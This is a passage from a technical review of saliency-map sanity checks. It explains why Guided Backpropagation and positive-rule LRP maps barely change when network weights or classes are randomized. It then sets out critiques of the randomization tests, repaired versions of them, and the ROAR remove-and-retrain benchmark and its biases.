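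Adding layers makes little difference as long as their weights are random. The signals that reach the bottom layer still roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero, so the same averaging applies. In a randomly weighted VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

### What training changes

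After training, the filters no longer point in all directions. Many in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and drops out of the map. Higher layers remove more patches. The resulting map is a partial copy of the image, showing the object's outlines and little background, and this look made Guided Backpropagation popular.

Nie and colleagues argue that this copy doesn't depend on the class because all units in the first fully connected layer send back almost the same picture, so it hardly matters how a class weights them. This is the loosest step in their theory. They support it with histograms of the weights of two random units, but two units can have the same histogram with the weights arranged quite differently. Their experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching from one random class to another changed the gradient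 map far more than the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two still showed the panda much as before.

They then mixed trained and random layers. As they loaded trained weights from the first layer up, each additional convolutional block removed more of the background from the map. Once all the convolutional layers had their trained weights, whether the fully connected layers were trained or random made almost no difference. Randomizing only the first layer blurred the map, while randomizing only one layer in the last convolutional block hardly changed it.

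By this account, randomizing the convolutional layers should change a Guided Backpropagation map, because the background should return. Yet Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change however much of the network they randomized. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps from changing when early layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation still fails the test, because its map stays the same when the last layer, which determines the class, is randomized. But it ignores only the later layers.

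No theorem covers Guided Backpropagation's insensitivity to the weights in trained networks, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still lists it as an empirical finding.

### Multiplying matrices without negative entries

Leon Sixt and his co-authors later studied a larger family of methods. Many of them start from the class score and pass it backward layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is the best known. In one popular version, the $z^+$-rule, only positive contributions count. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, they receive 3/4, 1/4 and none of its relevance.

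For a given image, each layer's rule is a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, and the map is the product

$$r = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

where $v$ marks the class to be explained. Every column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is a mixture, with non-negative weights, of the columns of $Z_1$, so it lies in the cone between them. Each further multiplication narrows the cone. Sixt and colleagues prove that as the number of matrices grows, all columns approach a single direction, provided the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two are at right angles. Such a product has rank one and can be written as $c\gamma^\top$. Then

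$$(c\gamma^\top)\,v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

so every class gives a multiple of the same map $c$, and rescaling the map to full brightness removes the multiple.

Suppose that every layer has the matrix $A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$.

| Product | Columns | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| $A^2$ | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| $A^3$ | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 |

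If one class starts from $(1, 0)$ and another from $(0, 1)$, their maps are the two columns. The maps clearly favour different pixels after one layer, but after three layers, at full brightness, they differ by only 7 percent at either pixel.

Negative entries can keep the columns from lining up. The columns of $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, for example, are at right angles and stay that way after any number of multiplications. But if both off-diagonal entries are −1, the columns end up pointing in opposite directions, and changing the class only flips the map's sign. Sixt and colleagues saw such flips with some methods when they randomized the last layer.

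The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so "When Explanations Lie" simulated how fast the columns align. For random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, the columns' directions were indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this down because each unit passes its relevance only to nearby positions, so the columns align only locally at first.

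### Which methods converge

To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagated both down, and computed the cosine between the results at each lower layer. They called this measure cosine similarity convergence. A value of 1 means that nothing above the chosen layer can change the map's direction. They tested VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small images, using five random vectors for each of 200 images.

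| Method | Treatment of negative values | Does it converge? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with the $z^+$-rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Removes negative contributions | Yes, as the theorem implies |
| LRP with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Keeps them at half the weight of positive ones | Yes |
| LRP with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | Keeps them at nearly the same weight | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
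| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Keeps them, but uses estimated signal directions | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Removes negative or small signals at each ReLU | Yes |
| LRP without separate signs (equals gradient times input on ReLU networks) | Keeps them | No |
| DeepLIFT | Keeps both signs and lets them mix | No |

The converging methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, except for LRP with $\alpha = 5$ on VGG-16. The $z^+$-rule came within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer network. For these methods, maps for the correct class and maps for a random class were almost identical by SSIM, while for the other methods SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. Methods that use the unmodified gradient, such as Integrated Gradients, or that treat the network as a black box, such as LIME, don't have this problem because they don't alter the backward pass.

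The table includes Guided Backpropagation because of the measurements. The theorem doesn't apply to it because its backward pass includes a ReLU and is therefore not a matrix product, so Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie's analysis instead. RectGrad, a close relative, blocks a signal unless activation times signal exceeds a threshold. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), which introduced RectGrad, proves that it becomes Guided Backpropagation when the threshold is zero.

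In the 2018 experiments, Guided Backpropagation and its product with GradCAM failed the randomization test, but nothing indicated that LRP's positive rule would fail it too. With the matrix argument, researchers can tell which rules are at risk before running a network. Sixt and colleagues checked the cause by changing DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance no longer influenced each other. This left two separate products of non-negative matrices, and the method converged, as they had predicted. For most of the other failures, though, the experiments came first. A reviewer of an earlier paper had encouraged the group to report randomization tests, and they developed the theory from the results.

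Other researchers had noticed that the maps were insensitive to the class and tried to fix this, for instance by subtracting the map for all other classes or by using a signed rule in the top layers only. According to Sixt and colleagues, these changes make the maps differ more between classes, but the lower layers still converge. On VGG-16, using the signed rule in the top layers could make regions of the map brighter or darker but did not bring out different details.

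The failure may not matter for some uses. Researchers had applied the positive rule to brain scans to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease. Sixt and colleagues think low-level features may be enough there, since the disease affects the whole brain and a scan contains no competing evidence. The failure matters a great deal for a photograph of a cat and a dog, which contains evidence for both classes.

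### Maps as information that gets through

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, objected to having two separate theories for these methods, since they give similar maps. They observed that Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and the $z^+$-rule all delete terms that count against a layer's activations. ReLU activations are never negative, so deleting the negative signals increases the product of signals and activations and makes the backward signal more like the activations.

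For one hidden layer with many random units, Zheng and colleagues prove that any such rule approximately returns the input. Their proof requires only that the weight vectors be equally likely to point in every direction, so Nie's theorem, which assumes the weights follow a bell curve, is a special case. They also prove that when the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a signal that matches a layer's activations yields a map at least as close to the input as a random signal does. A signal that resembles the activations in an upper layer therefore helps produce a similar resemblance in the layers below. Randomizing the upper weights doesn't disrupt this process, which is how they explain the failed sanity check.

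The 2025 account differs from the rank-one account in a testable way. Under the rank-one account, changes to the upper layers can't affect the map if the lower layers have already converged, whereas under the 2025 account, damage that breaks the chain of resemblances should change it. Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, and the maps lost much of their content. This is evidence against a blanket claim that the upper layers are irrelevant. It is weaker evidence against the theorem, which excludes zero columns and columns at right angles, because zeroing most of the weights tends to create both.

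They also compared ways of drawing random weights. Weights spread evenly over a ring reproduced the input about as well as bell-curve weights, while drawing each weight separately from a uniform distribution did much worse. They treat this as evidence against Nie and colleagues, but that earlier work proved only that bell-curve weights are sufficient, not that other weights do worse.

Under another proposed reading of the maps, a bright pixel shows part of the input information that the network used in its decision, rather than a score for how much the pixel mattered. A random network filters out little, so its map resembles the whole photograph, while a trained one filters out the background as the input passes up through the layers. Its proponents tested this reading by feeding maps back into a trained classifier as if they were images. The decision stayed much the same for some images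 and changed considerably for others. The network had classified the images in the stable group correctly more often, so the maps do seem to contain something that it relies on. But "used in the decision" is too strong for a map that looks the same whichever class it is computed for. Such a map can show what information reached the upper layers, but not why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

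## Criticism of the randomization tests themselves

The earliest objection to the randomization tests concerned how the maps were drawn. In their 2018 reply, Sundararajan and Taly blamed the use of absolute values for both the misleading pictures and the high correlations. They drew the positive and negative scores of Integrated Gradients in separate channels. For a handwritten 8, the trained network's scores covered whole strokes. As more layers were randomized, parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative and the strokes broke up. The new pictures showed a change that the original pictures had hidden, but Sundararajan and Taly left open how viewers would interpret it.

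### Images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much multiplying by the input contributes to the similarity between saliency maps before and after randomization. They randomized an Inception network step by step from the top and computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $(x - \bar{x})$. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM with the original map was little more than half what it was with the factor.

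They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Integrated Gradients scores every number in the list, and the researchers summed these scores to get one per token. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, which leaves little of the input's own pattern. With or without the input factor, the median similarity between the maps before and after randomization was close to zero.

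Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that the findings for images do not transfer directly to text. Their comparison is weaker than it looks because they used SSIM for images but cosine similarity, which takes signs into account, for text. When they applied Spearman's rank correlation to the image maps, it also fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was random, with or without the multiplier. Some of the contrast between images and text may therefore come from the choice of measure. Their advice to compute the map with and without the multiplier and see how much of the picture disappears still holds.

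They also warned that large changes in a map may be partly calculation error. Random weights probably make the network's output less smooth, which makes the gradients noisier and the numerical approximation of the integral less accurate.

### When the correct map has little room to change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in the tests. In both the weight and label tests, a correct map of an MNIST digit may highlight the same strokes for the original and randomized networks, because even a random network can represent the digit well. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem, since they show a single centred object that determines the label.

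They put this in causal terms. The task $T$ determines which images $X$ the researchers use and what the trained model $M$ has learned, and the map $S$ depends on both $X$ and $M$. The task therefore links the model to the map by a second route, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$. To remove its influence, Yona and Greenfeld average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

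Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues had, in effect, used only the natural task for each image.

The 2018 test compares a trained network with a random one on the same image. Holding the image fixed already prevents it from confounding the comparison, so "confounding" is not quite the right word for the test's weakness, which is that the result can depend on the task the network was trained for. A network trained to name the digit and one trained to spot a missing half differ from a random network in different ways, so a test with only one of them may miss a dependence that the other would reveal.

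Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network had to differ from a random network's. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognize which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit and trained two networks on the same images, one to name the digit and one to name the addition. Both networks reached 99 percent accuracy.

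The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it classified about 77 percent of the test pairs correctly.

In a picture of an espresso and a baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, with both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation. The maps of a random ResNet-18 and of the pretrained network before fine-tuning covered both halves of the picture. On the digit tasks, both methods also produced maps that differed from the random network's. The evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores, but the differences are easy to see.

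### Whether this clears Guided Backpropagation

Yona and Greenfeld saw no remaining reason to prefer the plain gradient based on these tests. Their results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model, but are compatible with the theory and measurements of the method's insensitivity, because those concern a different change to the network.

Guided Backpropagation depends on a network's lower layers and little on its upper ones. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely random networks or networks trained on different tasks, so the lower layers could differ too. If a network has learned to discard baboons in its lower layers, its Guided Backpropagation map won't show a baboon. The rank-one argument and the related experiments instead cover the case where the lower layers stay the same and only the class or the last layer changes.

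Researchers cannot answer that question with the espresso task, because the network has no "baboon" output to compute a map for. They need an image with evidence for two of the network's classes, such as the cat and dog photograph for which Guided Backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for both.

The 2018 verdict that Guided Backpropagation is inadequate for debugging was therefore too broad. If a network is supposed to ignore half of the image, the map may show that the network uses that half. But the map still doesn't show why the network answered "cat" and not "dog".

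Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both methods pass a carefully designed version of the test, it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They suggested comparing methods on one artificial task at a time instead. The correct map is known in such tasks, so researchers can grade the maps directly and hardly need the random network.

### Why noisy maps score well

Another way to judge Guided Backpropagation is to hide the pixels it highlights and see whether the network's prediction gets worse. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) did this with three ImageNet networks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. For each of 1,000 images, they took the 30 regions that a map scored highest and replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy. If the network relies on those regions, its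 confidence should fall quickly.

By this measure, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Under top-down randomization, the ranking was roughly reversed. Most of the team had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, as Sundararajan and Taly had in theirs, but anyone can check their explanation by looking at the formula for SSIM.

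For the same patch in two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a comparison of the means by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ a small constant. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given means and as long as the covariance is not negative, maps with no covariance get the lowest expected SSIM. Two patches of unrelated noise have no covariance, so they receive the score of a method that is perfectly sensitive to the weights.

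Suppose two methods produce the same underlying signal, and the signal before and after randomization has a correlation of 0.6. The first method adds no noise, while the second adds fresh noise with three times the variance of the signal. The noise doesn't change the covariance but quadruples each variance, so the correlation falls to $0.6/4 = 0.15$. If $C_2$ is negligible, the SSIM factor falls by the same proportion. The second method looks four times better on the test, although its signal is no more sensitive to the weights.

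This matters for gradients because in deep ReLU networks they vary so erratically from one input to the next that their statistics resemble noise. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are less affected because they average out some of this variation.

Other similarity measures have the same problem. In an earlier and longer version of the paper, Binder and colleagues (2022) prove similar results for Spearman's rank correlation and for the mean squared difference. If each map is first scaled so that its squared values average 1, two unrelated maps with means near zero have an average squared difference of 2. Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps came close to this value, which the team regarded as a sign of noise. But a noise-free method whose map changed completely would also reach 2, so a value near 2 doesn't distinguish noise from a complete change in the map.

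### What stays in place below the random layers

Binder and colleagues' other argument is that top-down randomization leaves much of the network unchanged. If $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part, the output is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is. A correct map must therefore give that pixel zero attribution both before and after randomization.

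To illustrate this, they kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16, randomized the rest five times and computed LRP maps for photographs of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. The outline of the fish stayed relevant in every map, and the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant. The choice of LRP weakens the demonstration somewhat, because the version they used gives extra weight to positive contributions, and the theorem by Sixt and colleagues shows that strict rules of this kind converge to a single map. The persistence of the fish may partly reflect that defect.

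They also have a theorem that doesn't depend on any attribution method. Take a unit with random bell-curve weights and two groups of inputs, $X_L$ and $X_S$, where every activation in $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any in $X_S$. If the large group contributes positively to the unit, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is no higher than

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

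With groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6 percent. With nine small activations for every large one, it rises to 17 percent. Regions that strongly activated the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the random output too, and maps that follow the activations will keep highlighting them.

The theorem concerns a single unit and the size of contributions. Randomization doesn't preserve their sign, since a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a large activation that supported the class before randomization may count against it afterwards. Binder and colleagues therefore consider the test most misleading when it uses absolute values, which Sundararajan and Taly also complained about.

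Skip connections preserve even more information. Each block in a ResNet adds its result to a copy of its input, so information can bypass a randomized layer. When the team randomized one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones and the LRP map hardly changed, as it should when the network's outputs stay similar.

That example is a stronger objection to randomizing single layers than to the full top-down procedure, which starts with the layer that computes the class scores. In later experiments with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this first step reduced accuracy to about 0.1 percent, which is chance for 1,000 classes. From then on, the map explains a different score. It may still highlight the same regions, but the original reasons for highlighting them no longer apply.

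The occlusion and randomization results conflict less than they first appear to. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring it will lower the network's confidence regardless of how the map located it. A map that shows where activations are strong can therefore do well on the occlusion test without depending on the class. Binder and colleagues concede that blurring patches makes images partly implausible and that hiding regions in other ways gives different results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) also cites work that ran sanity checks on such faithfulness measures and found them unreliable. The occlusion results do not invalidate the randomization results, but they do show that a method can fail a randomization test and still find pixels that the network relies on.

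### Two repaired tests

Two members of Binder's team then tried to fix the weight randomization test. They and two others presented a first version of this work, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), at a NeurIPS workshop. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported fuller results.

Their smoothed test reduces the noise by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, so that the strong activations in the lower layers disappear first. Smoothing raised the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods considerably but barely affected Guided Backpropagation or LRP's positive rule. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

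This confirms that noise had made the gradient look better than it should have, but smoothing removed only about a tenth of the gap between the methods. The rest may be a real difference or noise that the averaging didn't remove. Smoothing also changes what the test measures, because people who use gradient maps see them with the noise.

The order of randomization made a more visible difference. Guided Backpropagation and LRP's positive rule seemed almost unaffected when the team randomized layers from the top down, but changed much more when they started from the bottom. Both orders end with a fully random network, so the results differ only at the intermediate steps. This fits the earlier finding that Guided Backpropagation depends mainly on the lower layers. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

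The complexity-based test drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts a map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$ and $B$ the number of bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after full randomization, $(\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e))/\xi(e)$, for the original map $e$ and the new map $\hat{e}$. With four bins, a map with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent has an entropy of 0.94. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is 0.47. Hedström and colleagues expect such a rise because a random network's output is more uncertain, so a faithful map should contain less information.

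A map of pure noise already has high entropy, which can't rise much further, so the test largely removes the map's advantage. But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If randomization moved every bright pixel to a new place without changing the histogram, the score would be zero, even though nothing of the original explanation remained.

Under the new score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reversed the best-known result of 2018. No method was consistently the best across datasets and networks. In some settings, random maps ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins.

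The team also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or the network changes slightly and different results when the change is disruptive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. One of the repaired versions came first in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, though in several cases by less than a standard deviation. The best score was 0.74. The repairs made the test somewhat more reliable, but researchers still can't trust the rankings it produces.

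### Pass or fail, but no ranking

Binder and colleagues accept that a change in the weights which alters a network's behaviour should also alter its explanation. But they would use the similarity score only to check whether randomization changes the map at all. Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passed by that standard, including Guided Backpropagation. The check would still exclude an edge detector, but it excludes very little else.

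Setting a stricter threshold means deciding how much the map should change, and the right amount depends on the image, the network and the question. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the weight test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. It counts SmoothGrad as passing, although SmoothGrad's map of a randomized network still resembles the output of a noisy edge detector. A test that required complete change would fail SmoothGrad, perhaps wrongly, since a random convolutional network can respond to edges.

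Failing a randomization test is informative when the correct map would have to change. If a photograph contains evidence for both a cat and a dog, a map explaining why the network chose "cat" over "dog" should change when the class or the last layer changes. An MNIST image contains only a single digit, so there is little reason to expect a different map.

The randomization tests don't justify ranking methods by how much their maps change. If one method has an SSIM of 0.2 and another has 0.4, the first may depend more on the weights or may just be noisier. A program that ignored the network and drew new random pixels each time would rank at or near the top.

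## How explainability research changed after 2018

Researchers adopted the weight randomization test despite these objections. By 2023, a paper on a new attribution method might include a short "Sanity Check" section reporting that the method passed. There is less evidence that the 2018 results changed which methods people used or how they used them. Meanwhile, several researchers, including some from the 2018 team, developed harder tests of whether the highlighted pixels matter and whether a map helps anyone find a fault.

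### A section headed "Sanity Check"

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) introduced SUNY, a method that removes or keeps parts of an image, or filters of the network, and records how the probability of a class changes. They compared it with seven other methods on the correctly classified images from two validation sets, of 50,000 and 5,794 images. For the weight randomization test, they showed maps for a single photograph. The maps changed as more of a VGG-16 was randomized, so they declared that SUNY passes the test.

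Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) ran a more thorough test in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. Their network is a variant of the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The variant computes the class score by adding up contributions from the patches, and these contributions serve as the saliency map. When they randomized the network from the top down, the new map's correlation with the original dropped below 0.5 at the first step and then levelled off. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

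A low correlation is only weak evidence for these maps. Each patch's score is its contribution multiplied by the final layer's weights, so new weights in that layer were bound to change the scores. The architecture is a better argument for the maps, because the patch scores add up to the class score.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan and colleagues applied both 2018 tests to object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects. They ran Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each on three detectors, and scored the maps for 15 detections by eye. All four methods received the same high score on EfficientDet-D0 and the same lower score on SSD. The methods differed only on Faster R-CNN, where both versions of Guided Backpropagation came last. The team concluded that the outcome depends more on the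 detector than on the method.

Guided Backpropagation scores well on EfficientDet-D0 because the model has no ReLUs, which are where the method deletes negative signals. Without them it acts like the plain gradient, so its score is effectively the gradient's. The paper is also inconsistent about Faster R-CNN. One passage treats every method as passing because the maps changed, but the captions and conclusion describe this detector as failing because a checkerboard pattern in its maps kept the SSIM high after randomization. Both verdicts are defensible, since there is no agreed threshold for passing.

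*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a reporting checklist that includes at least one of the two randomization tests, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The sanity check takes up one line in each of its two worked examples. Its table of earlier results cites the 2018 paper and gives Integrated Gradients and gradient times input a tick for the weight test, without noting that the 2018 paper reported that the shape of the bird stayed visible in both methods' maps.

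The view that the check became a formality has some merit. A handful of papers can't show how common this is, but a published pass would carry little information anyway, because a researcher whose new method failed would probably fix it or not publish it.

### Whether the failed methods disappeared

Guided Backpropagation remained in the literature. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) includes it in its comparisons, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe it alongside the gradient, DeconvNet and RectGrad. They call its inability to show which features count against an output a clear drawback. Neither case proves that anyone relied on the maps, because researchers often compare a new method with a weak one, and a review has to cover old methods.

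Some later comparisons did leave out Guided Backpropagation. Xuan and colleagues, for example, considered only methods that give different maps for different classes, which would rule it out. The seven methods they chose included Grad-CAM and several methods derived from it. But they justified their choice by the class requirement, not by the 2018 results.

In medicine, Sarpong and Commey describe an emerging consensus that researchers should use methods with documented sanity-check results, report several methods side by side, and involve domain experts in evaluation. These recommendations are not evidence of what researchers who work with scans actually do.

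### Removing pixels and retraining

A saliency map can depend on every weight in a network and still highlight the wrong pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested directly whether attribution methods find the pixels that matter. Its benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour. ROAR then trains a new network from random weights on the altered images. If the method found the pixels that matter, this network should do worse than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced.

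Hooker and colleagues retrained the network because images with pixels greyed out differ from the ones it was originally trained on. When they removed a random 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the mismatch with the training images rather than from lost information. The same problem may affect the occlusion test on which Guided Backpropagation had done well.

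The team tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs. They also tried the reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but this did a poor job of distinguishing between the methods. In total, they made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. With 90 percent of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three were only 3.62 percentage points apart on ImageNet. The gradient had passed the 2018 weight randomization test and Guided Backpropagation had failed it, but the two performed almost the same on the new benchmark, so passing the earlier test did not indicate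 whether a method finds informative pixels.

Plain SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies per image, didn't help either. Two close relatives did far better than random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map $g$ before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps:

$$\operatorname{Var}(g) = \overline{g^2} - \bar{g}^{\,2}$$

The two methods are nearly the same when the average map $\bar g$ is close to zero, as it seems to be for many images. Squaring moves pixels with strongly negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Squaring alone made the three basic methods slightly better than choosing pixels at random, but it doesn't explain most of the gain. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both successful methods tended to remove whole objects, and left the reason to future work.

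Their main reservation was that the network they score is not the one that produced the maps. An artificial dataset, which they built to show that ROAR works, also shows why this matters. Each example has 16 features

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain any signal. The team ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. A linear model that they did not retrain got worse quickly as features disappeared. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 percent of the features were gone, and Hooker and colleagues counted this as the correct answer.

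But the 12 features contain $\eta$, the disturbance that hides the signal in the other four, so a least-squares model can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. The original model could well have relied on features that score as worthless under ROAR. The benchmark measures how much information about the label is lost when the top-ranked pixels are removed, not how much a particular network used those pixels.

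The amount of training required limited the benchmark's use. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each. This took 120 training runs, so it used only CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. The 2021 study that included Guided Backpropagation used CIFAR-10 for the same reason. In that study, removing up to 70 percent of the pixels that Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients ranked highest did not change accuracy.

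### A reward for blurry maps

The retraining benchmark is also biased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) cites eleven papers that had used the benchmark to compare methods. The paper tests two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs without using a network to choose them. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, in percent.

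| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

ROAR scores a rectangle as a far better explanation than scattered pixels, although neither contains any information about the model. A missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so a network can still classify the image without it, while a rectangle can cover a bird's whole head. Some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come from the shape of the regions they select for removal.

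Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods and some baselines before ranking the pixels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, though often by a small amount. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved the score in 74. On ROAD, a later variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems, blurring improved the score in 78 comparisons and the largest-value filter did so in 76.

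Blurring can't add knowledge of the network. Let $X$ be the image, $A$ the map, $\tilde A$ the processed map and $Z$ everything specific to the model and the attribution method. If the processing step sees only the map, then

$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Song and colleagues also construct a case in which processing destroys all information about the model and still improves the score. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. One model's map ranks the first pixel higher and another model's map ranks the second higher. The processing step turns both maps into the same one, with the first pixel on top. Removing the top pixel now always removes the label, so the score is perfect, but the map no longer shows which model it came from.

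Some gains from blurring can be legitimate despite the inequality. If a map contains a real signal buried in noise, averaging neighbouring pixels can make the ranking more accurate without adding any information. The rectangle is stronger evidence against the benchmark, because there was no signal to uncover. The 2021 study had found the same effect. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the study's own method, possibly because its maps were smoother, and the difference disappeared when the study's own maps were smoothed too.

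Noisy maps do better on the randomization test and blurry ones on ROAR. A researcher who smooths a gradient map can therefore improve its ROAR score and worsen its randomization score without learning whether the map has become more accurate.

### Scores that add up but mislead

Some of the difficulty comes from what people expect of a single list of scores. In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues published theorems showing, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarizes them, that no attribution method can combine completeness, linearity and a criterion of faithfulness. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear.

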